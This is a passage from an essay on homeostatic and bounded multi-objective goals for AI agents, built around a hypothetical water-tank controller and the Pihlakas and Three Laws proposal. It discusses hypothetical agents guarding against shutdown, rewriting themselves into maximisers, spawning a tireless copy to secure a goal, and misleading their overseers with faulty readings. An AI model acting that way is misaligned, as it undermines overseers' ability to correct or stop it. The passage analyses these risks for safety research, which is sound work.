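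The theory also explains how animals act before a deviation occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received only the cue, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same early response because the response reduced the later deviation. Ashby's homeostat could not anticipate deviations like this. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a 2024 study of feeding, applies the approach with deep neural networks.

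This reward does not guarantee viability, because it still sums deviations over time. Suppose a deviation of more than 10 is fatal, but the agent's model does not include death. A single step at a deviation of 11 adds 121 to the total drive, while ten steps at 5 add 250. With little discounting, the agent will choose the fatal step. The designer would need to add a strict limit to prevent this. The theory also takes the setpoints as given.

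### Several bounded goals

Some AI safety researchers would give artificial agents goals of this kind. Roland Pihlakas and a co-author writing as Three Laws make the case in a post on an AI safety forum, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025). An agent that maximises one unbounded quantity can always do more, and may sacrifice everything else to do it. They propose several goals, each with a target, and suggest the reward

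−Σwᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the importance of each goal. Large deviations cost disproportionately more than small ones, so the agent has most to gain by attending to whichever need is furthest from its target, other things being equal. An agent that has made the 100 paperclips it was asked for can stop, as long as its other needs are also near their targets.

Pihlakas and Three Laws also expect such an agent to accept correction more easily. It would assume that people may change its targets, so it would have less reason to plan far ahead to protect the current ones. Once it had met those targets, it would gain little by preventing new ones. Both sources would still allow the agent to offer honest counterarguments.

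The argument is persuasive about excess but less so about shutdown. The water controller's goal, to be running, was strictly bounded, yet it was enough to make the controller disconnect its switch. An agent that has to keep a variable in range indefinitely has a reason to guard against interruption even when the variable is in range now. Much therefore depends on whether the agent treats changes to its targets as legitimate. Pihlakas and Three Laws acknowledge that the details still need development and testing.

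The squared formula also lets smaller deviations on some goals offset a larger one on another. With equal weights, missing one target by 3 gives a penalty of 9, while missing three targets by 2 each gives 12. The agent will prefer the single larger deviation even if a deviation above 2.5 on that variable is fatal. Pihlakas and Three Laws suggest that a rule such as not killing people may need absolute priority, but warn that a high-priority goal could then cause extreme losses elsewhere.

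### A lazy agent with a tireless helper

A reader commenting on the post objected that an agent with modest goals may build one that is less modest. Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant. It won't bother to build a fortress around the bin, but with little effort it could rent a server and run a copy of itself that doesn't dislike effort. The copy would work without limit to raise the probability of having exactly 100 paperclips from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. Giving the original agent other goals might not help, because it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

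The objection dates back to at least 2011, when Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent content with a given expected result may find that the easiest way to reach it is to turn itself into a maximiser. A commenter gave the example of an agent on a game show that wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. It has an even chance of receiving 8 paperclips or going on to the next round, where it can take 9 or refuse them and receive 10. Since the agent will accept 9 when offered them, its expected total at the start is 8.5, which is below its target. If it first rewrites itself as a maximiser, it will hold out for 10, and its expected total will be 9.

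Another commenter pointed out that an agent that wanted between 8 and 11 paperclips would not want to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many. A target range addresses the danger of overproduction, but it doesn't limit how far an agent will go to be certain it has met its target. The copy guarding the bin maximises that certainty without ever making a 101st paperclip.

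*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such an agent to a lazy person who creates a hard-working servant. It predicts that training could make an AI seem lazy, but that the trait would not last as the AI became much more capable and modified itself. The argument that an agent might build a helper is strong, but the prediction that no training could prevent this is much less certain, because it rests on a general judgement about which forms of planning are simple and stable.

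Pihlakas replied that bounded goals are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He rejected the claim that the helper had no downside, because the main agent would be responsible for whatever the helper did. He said a properly built helper would also respect the main agent's other needs and stop improving the walls once further work brought little benefit. He added that authorised people might be supposed to take the paperclips away, so keeping exactly 100 in the bin forever would be a misunderstanding of the task.

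This answer works only if the agent's goals already account for the harm a helper might do. Legal responsibility will not restrain an agent that does not care about it, and the agent in the reader's example has no interest in human norms. A safety filter does not rely on the agent's motives, so it can treat launching a helper as an action and block it if the helper might take the world out of K. But the filter would have to predict what the helper will do, and the definition of K would have to cover the things the helper might damage.

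### When the limits are wrong

The water controller can stay in K forever and still poison the town. Suppose K contains limits on the tank and the river but none on arsenic. If the controller is rewarded for saving electricity, it may switch to a nearby well that takes little electricity to pump from but is contaminated. The filter will allow this, and its guarantee will remain true, because the guarantee covers only the variables in K.

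The way a designer groups variables can also hide harm. If 1,000 households in a district each fall one litre short of their daily target, their squared shortfalls add up to 1,000. If the designer treats the district as one unit, its shortfall is 1,000 litres, which squares to a million. Pihlakas and Three Laws warn about this kind of error, where a large disadvantage to a group looks like many small ones to individuals.

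A limit can also be set in the wrong place. Suppose the designer requires only that the tank never run dry, but firefighters need a reserve of 200 cubic metres. The controller may let the tank fall almost to zero whenever electricity is expensive. Raising the minimum to 200 fixes this. If a power cut can stop the pumps for three hours while the town uses up to 120 cubic metres, the controller must have at least 320 in the tank whenever a cut could begin. If the designer raises the minimum to 400 to be safer, a power cut can take even a full tank down to 360. The robust kernel is then empty, which means the controller cannot guarantee the stricter limit from any starting level.

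Sometimes each limit is sensible but the system cannot meet them all. In a drought, the river brings 120 cubic metres an hour and the fish need 100, so the controller can take only 20, while the town still uses 40. A full tank will fall to the firefighters' reserve in 14 hours, and until then the controller meets every limit. K is therefore not empty, but the kernel is empty if the drought never ends.

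This calculation gives the town some warning, but someone still has to decide whether to ration water, bring it in by road or let the river fall. If nobody decides, the software's settings will determine the outcome. Once the spare water has gone, the squared formula with equal weights would set pumping at 30 cubic metres an hour, leaving the town and the river each 10 short. That may be a fair compromise, or it may kill the fish without giving the town enough water. The split depends on weights that somebody chose, perhaps without a drought in mind.

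### Who may revise them

Limits that were right at first can become wrong. Biologists may discover that the fish need 150 cubic metres an hour while they spawn, or the town may grow. In living things, some limits change without anyone deciding to change them. Barandiaran and Egbert note that animals gradually exposed to a poison can come to tolerate amounts that would have killed them at the start. A machine's designers have to decide who may change its limits and on what evidence.

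Who sets each limit should depend mainly on whom it protects. The owner of the pumps can decide how much wear on them to accept, but should not be able to lower the river's minimum flow alone, since that would harm other people. That decision should rest with a public body that answers to the people affected and has a duty to protect the river. Engineers can advise on which limits the system can meet.

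The controller can supply measurements and propose changes, but it should not approve them. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that an agent that is its own only judge cannot distinguish keeping a rule from thinking it has kept it, and this applies here even if one rejects their account of norms. The controller may also influence those who judge it. If the river authority relies entirely on the controller's readings, a faulty or misleading reading could lead it to relax a limit, so the authority would need its own gauge as well. Pihlakas and Three Laws say that an agent should neither resist changes to its targets nor induce them. They also propose a hierarchy of authority in which the people at the top are liable for unsafe actions further down.

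Stopping the controller should need less approval than relaxing a limit, if the stopped state is viable. Pihlakas and Three Laws suggest slowing a system gradually if it has become too important to shut down at once. For the town, this could mean reducing automatic pumping while people start the hand pump.

Every revision changes what the original guarantee covers. A tighter limit can make a violation unavoidable from the present state, as a sudden drop in a speed limit did for a fast driver. If the council may raise the firefighters' reserve from 200 to 300 cubic metres without notice, the controller must from now on keep at least 420 in the tank, instead of 320, whenever a power cut could begin. It cannot prepare for an increase to 400, because the tank is too small. The designer can therefore work out in advance which changes the system could handle immediately and which would need a larger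 tank first.

A guarantee also loses its value if people can redefine K after a violation and call the system safe. Each version of the limits needs a date, a reason and the name of whoever approved it, so an inspector can compare the tank's records with the limits that applied at the time.
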